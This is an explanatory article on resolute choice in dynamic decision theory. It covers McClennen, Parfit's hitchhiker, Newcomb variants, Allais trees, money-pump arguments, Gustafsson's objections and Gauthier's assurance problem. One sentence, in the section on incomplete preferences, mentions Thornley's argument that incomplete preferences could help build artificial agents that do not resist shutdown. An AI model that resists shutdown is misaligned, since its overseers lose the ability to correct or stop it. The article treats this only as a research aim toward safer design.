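# Resolute choice: committing to a plan and following it after it becomes disadvantageous

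## Plans, decision trees and three ways of choosing

Resolute choice is a rule for making decisions over time. An agent who follows it adopts the plan that is best at the outset and carries it out even if another act would later serve her better from that point on. The philosopher Edward McClennen named the rule in his book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). It is controversial because people who follow it sometimes knowingly do something when they have nothing left to gain from it. Its defenders answer that such people fare better overall than people who cannot follow through on their plans.

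The basic models of decision theory cover a single choice, which a table can represent with a row for each act and a column for each way the world might be. For a series of choices, theorists draw a decision tree, which branches out from a single point. The agent acts at some of the branching points, called her choice nodes, and chance or another person determines what happens at the others. Every path ends in an outcome that has some value for the agent. A plan names one option for each choice node she might reach, even if she never reaches it. This matters here because other people can respond to what someone would do in a situation that has not arisen.

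### The hitchhiker

Parfit's hitchhiker, a case that descends from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, shows what is at stake. In the original passage, quoted in the blog post *Reasons and persons what is self* (2013), a motorist breaks down at midnight in a desert and promises the only passing stranger a great reward for a lift home. He can pay only on arrival, and he cannot lie convincingly. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version with figures. A woman is dying in the desert, and a driver will take her to town only if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and give it to him. He cannot enforce this, but he can tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether she is lying when she agrees. Her life is worth $1,000,000 to her, and dollars stand for everything she cares about.

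If death in the desert counts as $0, reaching town and paying is worth $999,000, and reaching town and keeping the money is worth $1,000,000. The tree has a choice node in the desert, where she decides whether she intends to pay. The driver then judges whether she will pay. If he expects her to, she reaches a second choice node in town, where she either pays or doesn't. We assume for now that the driver never errs, and that he judges what she will actually do, not merely how sincere she feels.

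The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* distinguishes three ways of choosing in such a tree. A myopic chooser (the encyclopedia also calls her naive) assumes that she can follow any path and chooses the one that looks best now. In the desert, she notices that this driver rescues people who pay, so she sincerely decides to pay, without asking whether she will still think she should later. Once in town, she would reconsider, see no reason to part with the $1,000 in her account, and keep it. A driver who could test only her sincerity would rescue her and go unpaid, but this driver foresees that she won't pay and leaves her in the desert.

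A sophisticated chooser works backwards from the end of the tree. She predicts that in town she would compare $1,000,000 with $999,000 and keep the money, so she rules out the path on which she pays. Since the driver takes only people who will pay, she can't get the ride either. She ends with $0, like the myopic chooser, but she has foreseen this and will look for some way to change what happens at the last node. Suppose a lawyer in the back seat offers, for a fee of $100, to hold $5,000 of her savings until she has paid the driver, and to keep the $5,000 if she does not pay. Paying is now the cheaper option in town. The driver can see that too, so she gets her ride, at a total cost of $1,100.

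While still in the desert, a resolute chooser compares whole plans by what each would bring her, given how the driver would respond. The plan to pay brings $999,000 and the plan to keep the money brings nothing, so she adopts the plan to pay. In town she sees that keeping the money would leave her $1,000 better off, but she still pays, so she doesn't need the lawyer.

| Chooser | Conduct in town, if she gets there | Result with no lawyer | Result if the lawyer makes his offer |
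|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Keeps the money | $0 | $0 (she sees no need for him) |
| Sophisticated | Keeps the money unless the bond makes paying cheaper | $0 | $998,900 |
| Resolute | Pays | $999,000 | $999,000 |

Restoring the driver's 1 per cent error rate changes little. A hitchhiker who will pay can expect 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010, and one who will not can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. Paying is the better plan as long as the driver judges correctly more than about 50.03 per cent of the time.

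McClennen rests an important argument on small fees like the $100 one. In *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), an entrepreneur offers his services to a sophisticated chooser for a modest sum. She accepts, although she would do better, however events turn out, by acting as her own agent without a fee. The same chapter sets out the critics' obvious objection: people can make resolutions but cannot carry them out, because someone at a later node will choose just as she would if she had arrived there with no history. If so, the resolute hitchhiker would be a myopic one who wrongly believes she will keep to her plan, and the bottom row of the table would describe nobody. The objection assumes separability, the principle that what is rational at a choice node depends only on what the agent can still reach from it.

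### Devices, habits and changed wants

A person may also pay in town for reasons that are easily mistaken for resolute choice. The lawyer's bond is a precommitment, an outside device or side bet that removes a later option or attaches a penalty to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* gives the example of a worker who keeps spending what she meant to save, so she signs up for automatic deposits into a retirement fund that she cannot empty without a heavy charge. Ulysses removed the option entirely by having his crew tie him to the mast, so that he could hear the Sirens but not steer towards them. A more desperate measure is to interfere with one's own reasoning. In another of Parfit's stories, a man facing a robber takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that the robber's threats no longer sway him.

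A resolute chooser uses no commitment device. In town she still has both options, with their original payoffs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and McClennen all hold that adopting a plan can change what it is rational to do without changing the payoffs, though Bratman has since moved away from the idea that this means acting against one's current preferences. Resolute choice is attractive in practice partly because devices take time and money, and nobody can set one up for a situation she did not foresee.

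The hitchhiker might also pay to protect her reputation. If she crossed this desert every week and drivers talked to each other, paying would secure her future rides, and even a myopic chooser might hand over the $1,000. Habit can lead to the same act, since some people pay what they owe without ever comparing the alternatives. The resolute chooser does compare them. She knows that she could keep the money and that nobody would find out, and she pays because paying is part of the plan.

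A hitchhiker who would feel worse about cheating her rescuer than about losing $1,000 prefers to pay, and any of the three choosers with that preference would pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on decision theory uses this point against resolute choice. It argues that if an agent cares about honouring her commitments, that concern belongs in the description of the outcomes, and it is then hard to see what choosing against one's preferences could mean. It suggests that defenders may have in mind trees whose later "choice points" are not really points of free choice. On the usual reading of a tree, the article sides with sophisticated choice. The objection is serious, but it does not remove the hitchhiker's problem, because the dollar figures are stipulated to include whatever she feels about promises.

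The hitchhiker also wants the same things throughout. In the desert and in town, she would rather be alive with her $1,000 than alive without it. The only change by the time she reaches the cash machine is that the driver has already decided. Ulysses, by contrast, wants to get home until he hears the song, and then he wants to stay. Because his preferences change, the encyclopedia does not treat his case as one in which resolute and sophisticated choosers act differently.

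The subject nonetheless began with changing preferences. In a 1956 article, the economist Robert Strotz studied consumers who overvalue the near future and so abandon their own savings plans. McClennen credits him with the distinction between myopic and sophisticated choice. From 1976, Peter Hammond used the demand for consistency over time to defend standard expected utility theory. He argued that only agents who conform to the theory can always follow through on the path that looked best at the start. McClennen's *Connections* (1990), the next chapter of his book, describes resolute choice as an answer to that specific problem, a way for people whose methods of evaluation depart from the standard theory to stay consistent.

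### Three decision theories

Myopic, sophisticated and resolute choosers differ over how a choice made now should bear on later choices. How to score an act at a single moment is a separate question. The post *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* puts the two questions on separate axes in its map of the field, but maintains that a position on one restricts the positions available on the other. The three theories that matter here all score an act by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by the probability of getting it if one performs the act, then adding up the results. They all recommend the act with the highest total, but they disagree about how to interpret the "if" in that probability.

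Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent evaluates an act using the probabilities of the outcomes it would bring about. She holds fixed everything her act cannot influence, including the past, and considers what would happen if she performed each available act.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probabilities, which measure how likely each outcome is given that the agent performs the act. She picks the act that would be the best news. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate how this differs from causal reasoning with a person who can pick up a $1 note or a $100 note, but not both. An evidential reasoner infers that if she picks up the $1 note, she probably had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who buys $1 notes for $1,000 each. A causal reasoner concludes that if she had picked it up in her actual circumstances, she would just be poorer.

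Yudkowsky and Soares defend functional decision theory (FDT), in which an agent treats her decision as the output of a fixed procedure and asks which output would have the best results wherever that procedure runs or somebody predicts it. They compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if both work, they show the same answer to the same sum, so anyone who imagines one showing a different answer should imagine the other showing it too. A statistical association alone does not link a decision to an outcome in this way. If a hidden lesion caused both a love of smoking and cancer, but smoking itself did no harm, a follower of FDT would smoke, as would a follower of CDT. FDT requires reasoning about what would happen if a procedure gave an output that it logically cannot give, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody yet has a satisfactory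 account of how to do this.

### Newcomb's problem, closed and open

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophy in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and Box B is opaque. The agent may take only B (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already put $1,000,000 in B if she expected the agent to take only B, and has left it empty otherwise. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in B.

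| | B is full | B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A follower of CDT takes both boxes, whatever probability she gives to B being full. Her choice doesn't affect whether B is full, and taking both gets her $1,000 more in either case. *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology* illustrates the reasoning with a friend who can see into the closed box but may not report what is there. Whether the box is full or empty, the friend would want the agent to take both.

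A follower of EDT takes B only. Given that she does so, the chance that the box is full is 99 per cent, for an expected $990,000. Given that she takes both, her expectation is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. A follower of FDT also takes B only and arrives at the same two figures, but she derives them from the predictor's having modelled the procedure she is now using. One-boxers and two-boxers have not much persuaded each other. One-boxers point out that they end up rich. Two-boxers reply that the predictor has set out to reward irrational people, and that a rational person who finds less money has not thereby made a mistake.

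In the transparent version, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher (2006), both boxes are see-through. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in B if and only if she expects that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will leave the $1,000 behind. The payoffs are the same as in the table above, but the agent now knows which column she is in. Suppose the agent sees the million.

Followers of CDT take both boxes, for the same reason as before, and this time followers of EDT do too. Their case for one-boxing was that it would be good news about the contents of B, but now they can already see what B contains. If B is full, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking only B yields $1,000,000. Only followers of FDT leave the $1,000 when B is full, and because they are disposed to do so, only they usually see a full B. An agent disposed to take only B when both boxes are full, and to take the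 $1,000 when B is empty, expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. An agent disposed to take both boxes whatever she sees expects $11,000.

| | Newcomb, B closed | Transparent Newcomb, B visibly full | Hitchhiker, safe in town |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Take both | Take both | Keep the $1,000 |
| EDT | Take B only | Take both | Keep the $1,000 |
| FDT | Take B only | Take B only | Pay the $1,000 |

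The last two columns match, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is no coincidence. The driver provides something worth $1,000,000 if he expects the hitchhiker to give up $1,000 afterwards, and the predictor does the same if it expects the player to leave $1,000 behind. Many people nevertheless feel that one should pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this is because of how the stories are framed. One draws attention to death in a desert and the other to cash on a table, and cheating a rescuer seems wicked in a way that outwitting a predictor does not. They conclude that intuitions so easily swayed deserve little trust. This is a fair point, but it counts equally against the intuition that one should pay.

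The entries for CDT and EDT assume that the question is asked at the last node. If it is asked in the desert, before the driver has made up his mind, both theories favour a plan to pay, by $989,010 to $10,000, because adopting the plan both helps to cause the rescue and is evidence that it will happen. A sophisticated follower of CDT sees that this plan is better but also that she would not carry it out, so she is left to die. A resolute follower of CDT carries it out and lives. A follower of FDT does not need the earlier moment. She pays even if she first considers the question at the cash machine, and she leaves the $1,000 in the transparent box even if she had never heard of the predictor until she saw the million. A resolute follower of CDT can do the same if she had the chance to adopt a plan before the prediction. If she had no such chance, it is less clear that a plan she merely would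 have adopted can bind her.

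## The formal rule and the principle it gives up

The hitchhiker has to be resolute because a driver predicts what she will do. Resolute choice also departs from standard decision theory in decision trees where nobody predicts the agent's choices and chance makes all the other moves. McClennen stated his formal rule for such trees, and they show most clearly which principle the rule gives up.

### An Allais tree

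The economist Maurice Allais described a pair of preferences that many people share. These people prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million.

Expected utility theory assigns each outcome a fixed utility, u, and ranks lotteries by their average utility. On that theory, someone who takes the certain million must have

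u($1M) > 0.10 u($5M) + 0.89 u($1M) + 0.01 u($0).

Subtracting 0.89 u($1M) from both sides and adding 0.89 u($0) gives

0.11 u($1M) + 0.89 u($0) > 0.10 u($5M) + 0.90 u($0).

So she should also prefer the 11 per cent chance of $1 million, but most people don't. Their preferences violate the independence axiom. Under this axiom, anyone who prefers A to B must also prefer a chance of A to an equal chance of B, provided the two gambles are otherwise the same.

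The decision theorist Howard Raiffa turned the puzzle into a sequence of events, which Lotito sets out in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. An agent draws a ball from an urn that holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If the ball is orange, she gets nothing. If it is white, she chooses between $1 million for sure and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million. She must announce at 8.55 what she would choose, she draws at 9.00, and if the ball is white, she chooses at 9.05.

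At 8.55, planning to gamble gives her a 10 per cent chance (0.11 × 10/11) of $5 million, and planning to take the sure money gives her an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. She has the usual Allais preferences, so she plans to gamble. At 9.05, with a white ball in her hand, she would rather have the sure million.

The Allais preferences do not determine what she wants at 9.05. Someone who has them might still prefer the gamble then. But the economist Mark Machina pointed out that this preference would conflict with her plan in a second tree, where an orange ball pays $1 million. There she would plan to take the sure million, which guarantees her $1 million whatever she draws, but would switch to the gamble after drawing a white ball. Whichever she prefers at 9.05, her plan and her later preference conflict in one of the two trees.

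### McClennen's conditions

McClennen's conditions compare three ways of judging the options at a choice node. Here, an option is *planned* if it continues a plan that the agent found acceptable at the start. It is *chosen* if she finds it acceptable when she reaches the node, and *fresh* if she would find it acceptable in a tree that began at that node, with the same options and no history. In the Allais tree, the gamble is the planned option and the sure million is the fresh one.

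Dynamic consistency requires an agent's planned and chosen options to coincide at every node she can reach by following an acceptable plan. Separability requires her chosen and fresh options to coincide. If she satisfies both conditions, her planned and fresh options must also coincide. In the Allais tree they differ, so she violates at least one of the conditions.

Two more conditions determine which plans are acceptable. Suppose the agent could carry out any plan by pressing a single button at the start. Simple reduction requires her to rank the buttons by their possible outcomes and how likely each outcome is. Normal-form/extensive-form coincidence requires her to accept a plan she must carry out step by step if and only if she would accept the button for it. Together, they amount to what McClennen calls plan reduction, on which a plan is exactly as good as the lottery it gives her. These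 conditions make the gamble the planned option.

| Chooser | Simple reduction | Whole plan agrees with step by step | Dynamic consistency | Separability | What she faces in the Allais tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Keeps | Keeps | Drops | Keeps | 11% chance of $1M |
| Sophisticated | Keeps | Drops | Keeps | Keeps | 11% chance of $1M |
| Resolute | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Drops | 10% chance of $5M |

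The myopic chooser announces the gamble and then takes the million. The sophisticated chooser knows at 8.55 that she will take the million, so she announces that. She would have pressed a button for the gamble if there had been one, but she won't plan to gamble when she has to carry out the plan herself. The resolute chooser announces the gamble and, if she draws a white ball, gambles. Sophisticated and resolute choosers are both dynamically consistent, but the sophisticated chooser achieves this by planning only what she expects to choose later, while the resolute chooser makes her later choice follow her plan.

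The myopic and sophisticated choosers fare equally well here because neither can act before the draw. McClennen separates them with a tree that has smaller sums and offers an alternative to the draw. The agent can enter a draw that gives her a 34 per cent chance to choose between $2,400 for sure and a 33/34 chance of $2,500, or she can take a ticket that pays $2,401 with probability 34 per cent and $1 otherwise. At the start she most prefers a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, which she would get by entering the draw and planning to take the risk, but if she reached the choice she would prefer the sure $2,400. The myopic chooser enters the draw and takes the $2,400 if she gets the chance, so she has the same odds as the ticket but $1 less on each payoff. The sophisticated chooser takes the ticket. The resolute chooser enters the draw and takes the risk if she reaches the choice, which is the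 plan all three preferred at the start.

Sophisticated choice can also lead to a sure loss, as Jaffray (2013) shows in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions, and the agent dislikes betting on unknown odds. If she enters the game, she tosses a coin. After heads she may bet on red to win $100, or bet on black to win $100 and receive an extra $2 whatever happens. After tails she has the same choice with yellow in place of black. If she stays out, she gets $1 for certain, plus $100 if the result is heads and black or tails and yellow. (Jaffray uses a symbol for the small sums.)

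The sophisticated chooser predicts that she would bet on red after either toss, because she would give up $2 to know her odds. Entering therefore gives her a one-third chance of $100. Staying out gives her the same chance, since the coin cancels out the unknown proportions, plus $1. So she stays out. But if she had entered and bet on black after heads and yellow after tails, as a resolute chooser does, she would have won the $100 in the same cases and received $2 rather than $1. Staying out leaves her $1 worse off whatever happens.

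Giving up separability can also make the best plan harder to find. A sophisticated chooser can work backwards through a large decision tree, settling each part without looking at the rest. Jaffray points out that a resolute chooser can't rely on this method and may have to compare every plan directly, which can take too much computation even in a medium-sized problem.

### Hammond's derivation of expected utility theory

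McClennen developed his conditions while analysing Hammond's defence of expected utility theory, which starts from the idea that only consequences matter. In *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, Hammond (1988) considers rules that identify the acceptable options at every choice node of every finite tree. Grilo (2026), in a forum post of the same title, shares an AI-written, plain-language summary of the premises and reports that Hammond called it very good. The first premise is consequentialism: if two trees make the same consequences achievable, acceptable behaviour must lead to the same consequences in both, whatever their shape. Hammond also requires the rule to select the same options in the remaining part of a tree as it would if that part were a whole tree. He calls this requirement consistency, but it is separability in McClennen's terms.

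The independence axiom follows from McClennen's conditions. For any two lotteries A and B, there is a tree in which the agent reaches a choice between them with probability p and otherwise gets Q. By plan reduction, she plans to take A if and only if she prefers the whole lottery with A in it to the whole lottery with B in it. By dynamic consistency, she takes A at the node if and only if she planned to. By separability, she takes A at the node if and only if she prefers A to B outright. So she prefers A to B if and only if she prefers a chance p of A to the same chance of B, with Q otherwise in both cases, which is what the independence axiom requires.

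Hammond's premises also imply that her behaviour reveals a ranking without gaps or cycles. If we also assume that small changes in probabilities never abruptly make an acceptable option unacceptable, she must behave as if she maximised expected utility.

The proof is valid, so anyone who thinks the Allais preferences are rational has to reject a premise. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, McClennen (1990) argues that the conditions can conflict and that, once they are weakened to avoid the conflict, the usual foundations no longer hold. The conditions are distinct, though Hammond's slogan makes them look like one idea. Someone may care only about consequences and still deny that a choice at 9.05 must match the one she would make with no history.

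### Two readings of McClennen

It is not obvious what a resolute chooser does at 9.05. On one reading of McClennen, she can commit herself internally. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, a Kantian study of rational agency, supports this reading. It says that McClennen treats the earlier self as a controlling self whose resolve guides later choices, and that he gives the later self an incentive to comply when resolute choice would work out best for the person as a whole.

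Jaffray similarly interprets resolute choice as cooperation between a person's successive selves, who share some interests and cannot hide their intentions from one another. The later selves do not have to obey the first in everything. In a minimal version, each self makes only moves that belong to at least one undominated plan, where a plan is undominated if no other available plan does at least as well in every case and better in some. This stops the person from paying to end up where she started or paying to avoid information, but her moves together may still form a dominated plan.

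On the other reading, a resolute chooser's choice depends on parts of the tree that she can no longer reach, so she needs no special power of commitment. Machina's model, which Lotito treats as substantially equivalent to McClennen's, works this way. At 9.05 the agent still counts the 89 per cent risk of getting nothing, because she has borne that risk even though it did not materialise. She therefore compares a 10 per cent chance of $5 million with an 11 per cent chance of $1 million, as she did at 8.55, and gambles. She has no preference for the sure million to overcome, because she would prefer it only if the choice had come with no history.

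The two readings give different answers for an agent who first considers the matter after drawing a white ball. If resoluteness is a power of commitment, she may take the million because she has made no commitment, but if it is sensitivity to the earlier tree, she should still gamble. McClennen allows that what someone would have resolved, had she considered the question earlier, can bear on what she should do now. This brings him closer to the second answer, and the same reasoning would also apply to a hitchhiker who first thinks about paying when she reaches the cash machine.

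### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of offers that leads someone to pay for a thing she could have kept for free. In an example from *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022), a university in 1955 offers an academic a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays much more. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, and the full professorship to the associate one, because each higher rank has more prestige for slightly less money. The dean charges her $20 for each exchange. After three exchanges, she has her original contract and $60 less.

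Philosophers use such cases to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational. The standard money pump fails against a sophisticated chooser who knows all the offers in advance. Suppose only the last exchange carries a fee. She foresees that she would pay it, so at the second offer she is really choosing between the assistant professorship and the full professorship less $20. She prefers the assistant professorship and stops there without paying anything.

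Gustafsson therefore reverses the order. In his Upfront Money Pump, applied to the same contracts, the dean first asks for $20 to end the discussion and leave her with the full professorship. If she refuses, he will offer to swap it for the associate professorship, and if she refuses that too, for the assistant one. She knows she would accept the assistant post if he offered it, so when offered the associate post she would be choosing between those two, and would take the associate post. So she is now choosing between an associate professorship and a full professorship less $20. She prefers the latter, so she pays $20 for a contract she already had. A longer version extracts more than $1,000,000.

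A resolute chooser with the same preferences can refuse all three offers and keep the full professorship for free. Her cyclic preferences leave her with no favourite among the three contracts, but she can still rule out paying, because keeping the full professorship for free beats keeping it for $20 and also beats everything that keeping it for $20 beats. To carry out the plan, she must refuse the assistant professorship at the last offer, although she would rather have it. *Do Dynamic-Choice "Exploitation" Arguments Justify the Standard Rationality Axioms of Decision Theory?* credits McClennen with identifying plan reduction and separability as the two premises she can dispute in such arguments.

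### Gustafsson's case against resolute choice

*Money-Pump Arguments* relies throughout on separability, under the name Decision-Tree Separability. Gustafsson first assumes the principle, then defends it in a late chapter by arguing against each of six ways of being resolute.

The most direct way is to follow the plan against one's own preference. Gustafsson replies that the outcomes in the tree already include everything the agent cares about, so if she prefers to deviate all things considered, it is irrational not to. Gauthier defends following the plan because it still beats what she could have expected without adopting it. Gustafsson, following Bratman, answers that this comparison is out of date. At the last offer, the alternative to keeping the full professorship is the assistant professorship, which she prefers, rather than the position she would have been in without a plan. This answer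 is strong if reasons for acting can come only from comparing the outcomes still open to her. Defenders of resolute choice deny something close to this, so the disagreement depends on whether they can supply another kind of reason.

She might instead revise her preferences when she adopts the plan, so that she no longer wants the assistant professorship. Gustafsson takes this to support his view, because if she has to change her preferences to escape the pump, something was wrong with them. He considers the reply that people often have no preference between two options until they face them, and may then form one without having been irrational before. He answers that a preference is a disposition to rank options if one compared them, so someone who hasn't yet compared two options may already have a preference between them.

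Alternatively, adopting the plan might make her unable to deviate from it. Gustafsson finds this implausible, since people who have made a plan still seem able to abandon it. It also turns resolute choice into precommitment, as when Ulysses had himself tied to the mast.

He also argues against both proposals that if she can revise her preferences or disable her later options at the start, that is an extra move and should appear in the tree. The designer of the pump can then make the move costly enough that she won't make it, which leaves her in the original trap. This argument works against an agent who has to do something to herself before she can follow a plan. It is much weaker against Machina's agent, who makes no such move, so the designer has nothing to attach a cost to.

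Another proposal leaves the agent's ordinary preferences unchanged and adds a second-order preference for steadfastness, which motivates her to keep to the plan. Gustafsson objects that her overall preferences should already include any such concern, an objection close to the Stanford Encyclopedia's.

A more careful version counts keeping or abandoning the plan as part of the outcome. The professor then chooses between "full professorship, having kept to my plan" and "assistant professorship, having abandoned it", and she may prefer the first. Since this changes her options, the money pump may no longer arise. Gustafsson replies that without some limit on how finely one may describe outcomes, no sequence of choices would count as irrational. He proposes to treat two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. In his view, having adopted a plan gives her no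 reason to stick to it, so she isn't entitled to count keeping or abandoning it as part of the outcome.

Gustafsson also argues that she must not care for its own sake about avoiding being money-pumped. Once she can no longer have the full professorship for free, that loss is a sunk cost. A defender can object that in the upfront version nothing is sunk when the dean makes his first offer. Gustafsson answers that after refusing it she could no longer be money-pumped, so her special concern would disappear and she would accept a later swap. She therefore can't expect to keep the full professorship for free even at the time of the first offer, and should treat that outcome as already lost.

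Machina's well-known case supports the other side. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She does not mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. When Abigail wins the toss, the mother wants to give her the treat, although Benjamin's winning is now only something that might have happened. Gustafsson accepts this preference but says that it concerns fairness, because Abigail's getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from her getting it unfairly. The reply explains the case well, but it also shows how much his argument depends on a prior judgement about what people may rationally care about, since fairness passes his test and keeping to a plan does not. Gustafsson acknowledges that such restrictions depart from a purely formal decision theory.

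### Incomplete preferences

In the sixth, more modest approach, the agent follows her plan unless she prefers to deviate. This does not help the professor, who prefers to deviate, but it can protect someone whose preferences are incomplete.

An agent's preferences are incomplete if, for some pair of options, she neither prefers one to the other nor regards them as equally good. Suppose she cannot rank a full professorship against a seat in an orchestra, even if either comes with $20 more or less. She might swap the professorship for the orchestra seat, and then swap the seat for the professorship less $20. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she ends up with the job she started with and $20 less. She avoids this loss if she plans to keep the orchestra seat once she has it, and uses the plan to choose between options she cannot rank.

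The philosopher Elliott Thornley uses this difference to argue that the drawbacks of resolute choice depend on the kind of money pump. To escape the pump, an agent with cyclic preferences must at some point reject an option she strictly prefers, but an agent with incomplete preferences never has to, because her plan only decides between options that her preferences leave open.

Gustafsson agrees that his objection to acting against one's preferences does not apply here, but he questions why abandoning the plan would be irrational. In his example, an agent plans to keep A, turns down a swap for B, and is then offered a slightly worse version of B. She cannot rank A against either version. Her only reason for not planning to end up with the worse version was that the better one was available, and it no longer is. So he sees nothing irrational in her taking the worse version, though it makes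 her earlier refusal look foolish.

This shows at most that she may deviate from her plan, not that she would be irrational to keep to it. If she always keeps to it, she never pays for what she could have had for free. Gustafsson could answer that preferences are defective if they merely permit a rational agent to take a sure loss. That is a weaker objection than the one against the professor, whose preferences led her to pay even though she foresaw the whole scheme.

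Thornley argues that an agent who uses plans in this way still differs from one with complete preferences, and that the difference shows up across many choices. For any single series of trades, an observer could find a utility function that would have produced it. But the agent may reliably take the professorship with a $20 bonus over the professorship without it, yet choose at random between either of these and the orchestra. If she regarded the orchestra as exactly as good as each version of the professorship, she would have to regard the two versions as equally good, and she doesn't. Thornley also argues that incomplete preferences could help to make artificial agents that do not resist being shut down.

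Hammond's theorem does not rule out such preferences. Grilo explains in the discussion of his summary that, by stipulation in Hammond's framework, the rule always makes at least one option acceptable. If two are acceptable, the theorem treats them as equally good, but an agent who could not compare them and picked arbitrarily might behave the same way. The result shows that a complete ranking can represent her behaviour, but not that she must use one when she deliberates.

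## Why follow a plan that has become disadvantageous

Given Gustafsson's objections, defenders of resolute choice must explain why anyone should keep to a plan when another option would now serve her better. McClennen argues that keeping to the plan can benefit a person at every stage, even when she would rather abandon it. Gauthier instead argues that we should judge a way of deliberating by all the effects of having it, and that, by that standard, a way that lets people keep unwelcome commitments is better.

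### McClennen's cooperating selves

McClennen compares a person's earlier and later selves to people who can all gain by cooperating. On his account, the person has reason to choose resolutely when doing so leaves at least one of these selves better off than sophisticated choice would, and none worse off, judging each self by its own preferences. Economists call such a change a Pareto improvement. McClennen calls his requirement intrapersonal optimality.

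Johanna Thoma gives an example in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017). A woman likes to watch television in her coffee break. Before the break, she wants to watch one episode of a series and then go back to work. After one episode she wants to watch another, and after two she wishes she had stopped at one.

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the break | One episode | None | Two |
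| After one episode | Two | One | None |
| After the break | One | None | Two |

If she is sophisticated, she foresees that one episode would lead to two, so she watches nothing. If she is resolute, she watches one and stops. She prefers one episode to none at all three times, so at each of them she is better off for having been resolute. When she has to switch off, she would most like to keep watching, but she is still better off than if she had been unable to trust herself and had watched nothing.

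Resoluteness can also make a precaution unnecessary. In *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioral Welfare Economics*, DesRoches describes a man who values his health and knows that the cake in a cafeteria will tempt him. Thirst causes most of his craving, so if he is sophisticated, he drinks a litre of water before going in and then chooses the fruit. If he is resolute, he chooses the fruit without the discomfort of drinking the water. Even while the cake tempts him, he can see that this is the better way to end up with fruit. In *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, a chapter of the Kantian study mentioned earlier, Adrian Piper explains that McClennen's defence depends on advantages of this kind, which a person values both when she makes the plan and when she carries it out.

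Intrapersonal optimality is a demanding condition, and one of McClennen's own trees may fail it. In that tree, the agent can take a ticket that might pay $2,401 or enter a draw. If she wins the draw, she can choose between $2,400 for sure and a 33/34 chance of $2,500. Suppose the same draw settles the ticket, which pays $2,401 on a win and $1 on a loss. If she enters, wins and resolutely takes the risk, she does so while preferring the sure $2,400, so she must also wish she had taken the ticket. If she loses, she gets nothing, and the ticket would have paid $1. The plan looked best at the start, but neither possible later self gains from it. An agent of Machina's kind, who still counts the risks she has already borne, would not have this regret. Verbeek reports in *Justifying Rational Choice* that McClennen calls resolute choice superior only where the earlier and later selves can agree on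 what is best.

The hitchhiker easily meets the condition if we compare her with a sophisticated chooser who has no lawyer. In town she would like to keep the $1,000, but she would much rather pay it and be alive than have died in the desert.

Thoma doubts that a person's successive selves can cooperate in the way McClennen needs. Someone might resolve to watch one television episode and then want to watch another. If her selves are separate agents, the later self never agreed to stop, because the earlier self made the resolution before she existed. She is like a farmer who returns from a break to find that a neighbour has harvested the rest of his field, unasked, and expects the same in return. Helping the neighbour might be nice, but it would not further any of the farmer's aims. If the selves are one agent at different times, she has simply changed her mind, and her new preferences replace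 the old ones. Acting on the old ones would be as pointless as helping a neighbour who no longer wants help. Thoma sees no plausible middle position, in which the later self inherits the resolution but the earlier preferences still count against her own.

Bratman objects that by the time the later self acts, the earlier self is no longer there to cooperate with. Thoma does not think this objection is decisive, because Gauthier's view implies that people should keep an assurance even to someone who has died.

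Thoma's dilemma depends on a change of preferences, and the hitchhiker's preferences do not change. Even in the desert, she most wanted to be rescued and keep the money. She can therefore recognise the resolution as her own, and no new preference overrides it. But she has already received her share of the benefit, and doing her part now brings her nothing. This problem also arises between separate people, so comparing her selves to partners doesn't solve it.

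### Gauthier's argument from deliberation

*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) starts with two such partners, in a story adapted from David Hume. Two farmers would each do better by harvesting both fields together than by working alone. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's in a fortnight. Once the first farmer has had help, returning it would only make him worse off, because he is indifferent to his neighbour and is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect. The neighbour knows this and will not help without expecting help in return, so they both harvest alone.

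The first farmer is a poor liar and his neighbour is a good judge of sincerity, so the farmer needs to sincerely assure him that he will return the help. But the farmer cannot do this if he believes he will have sufficient reason not to return it and will act on that reason.

Gauthier rejects the reply that harvesting alone is the best a rational person can do here, as if rationality limited her the way a weak back limits what someone can lift. A weak back makes some acts impossible, but a rational person can perform any of the acts open to her, and she chooses among them according to her reasons. If she chooses correctly and can still expect to do worse by her own aim than she might have, he thinks we should suspect the account of her reasons.

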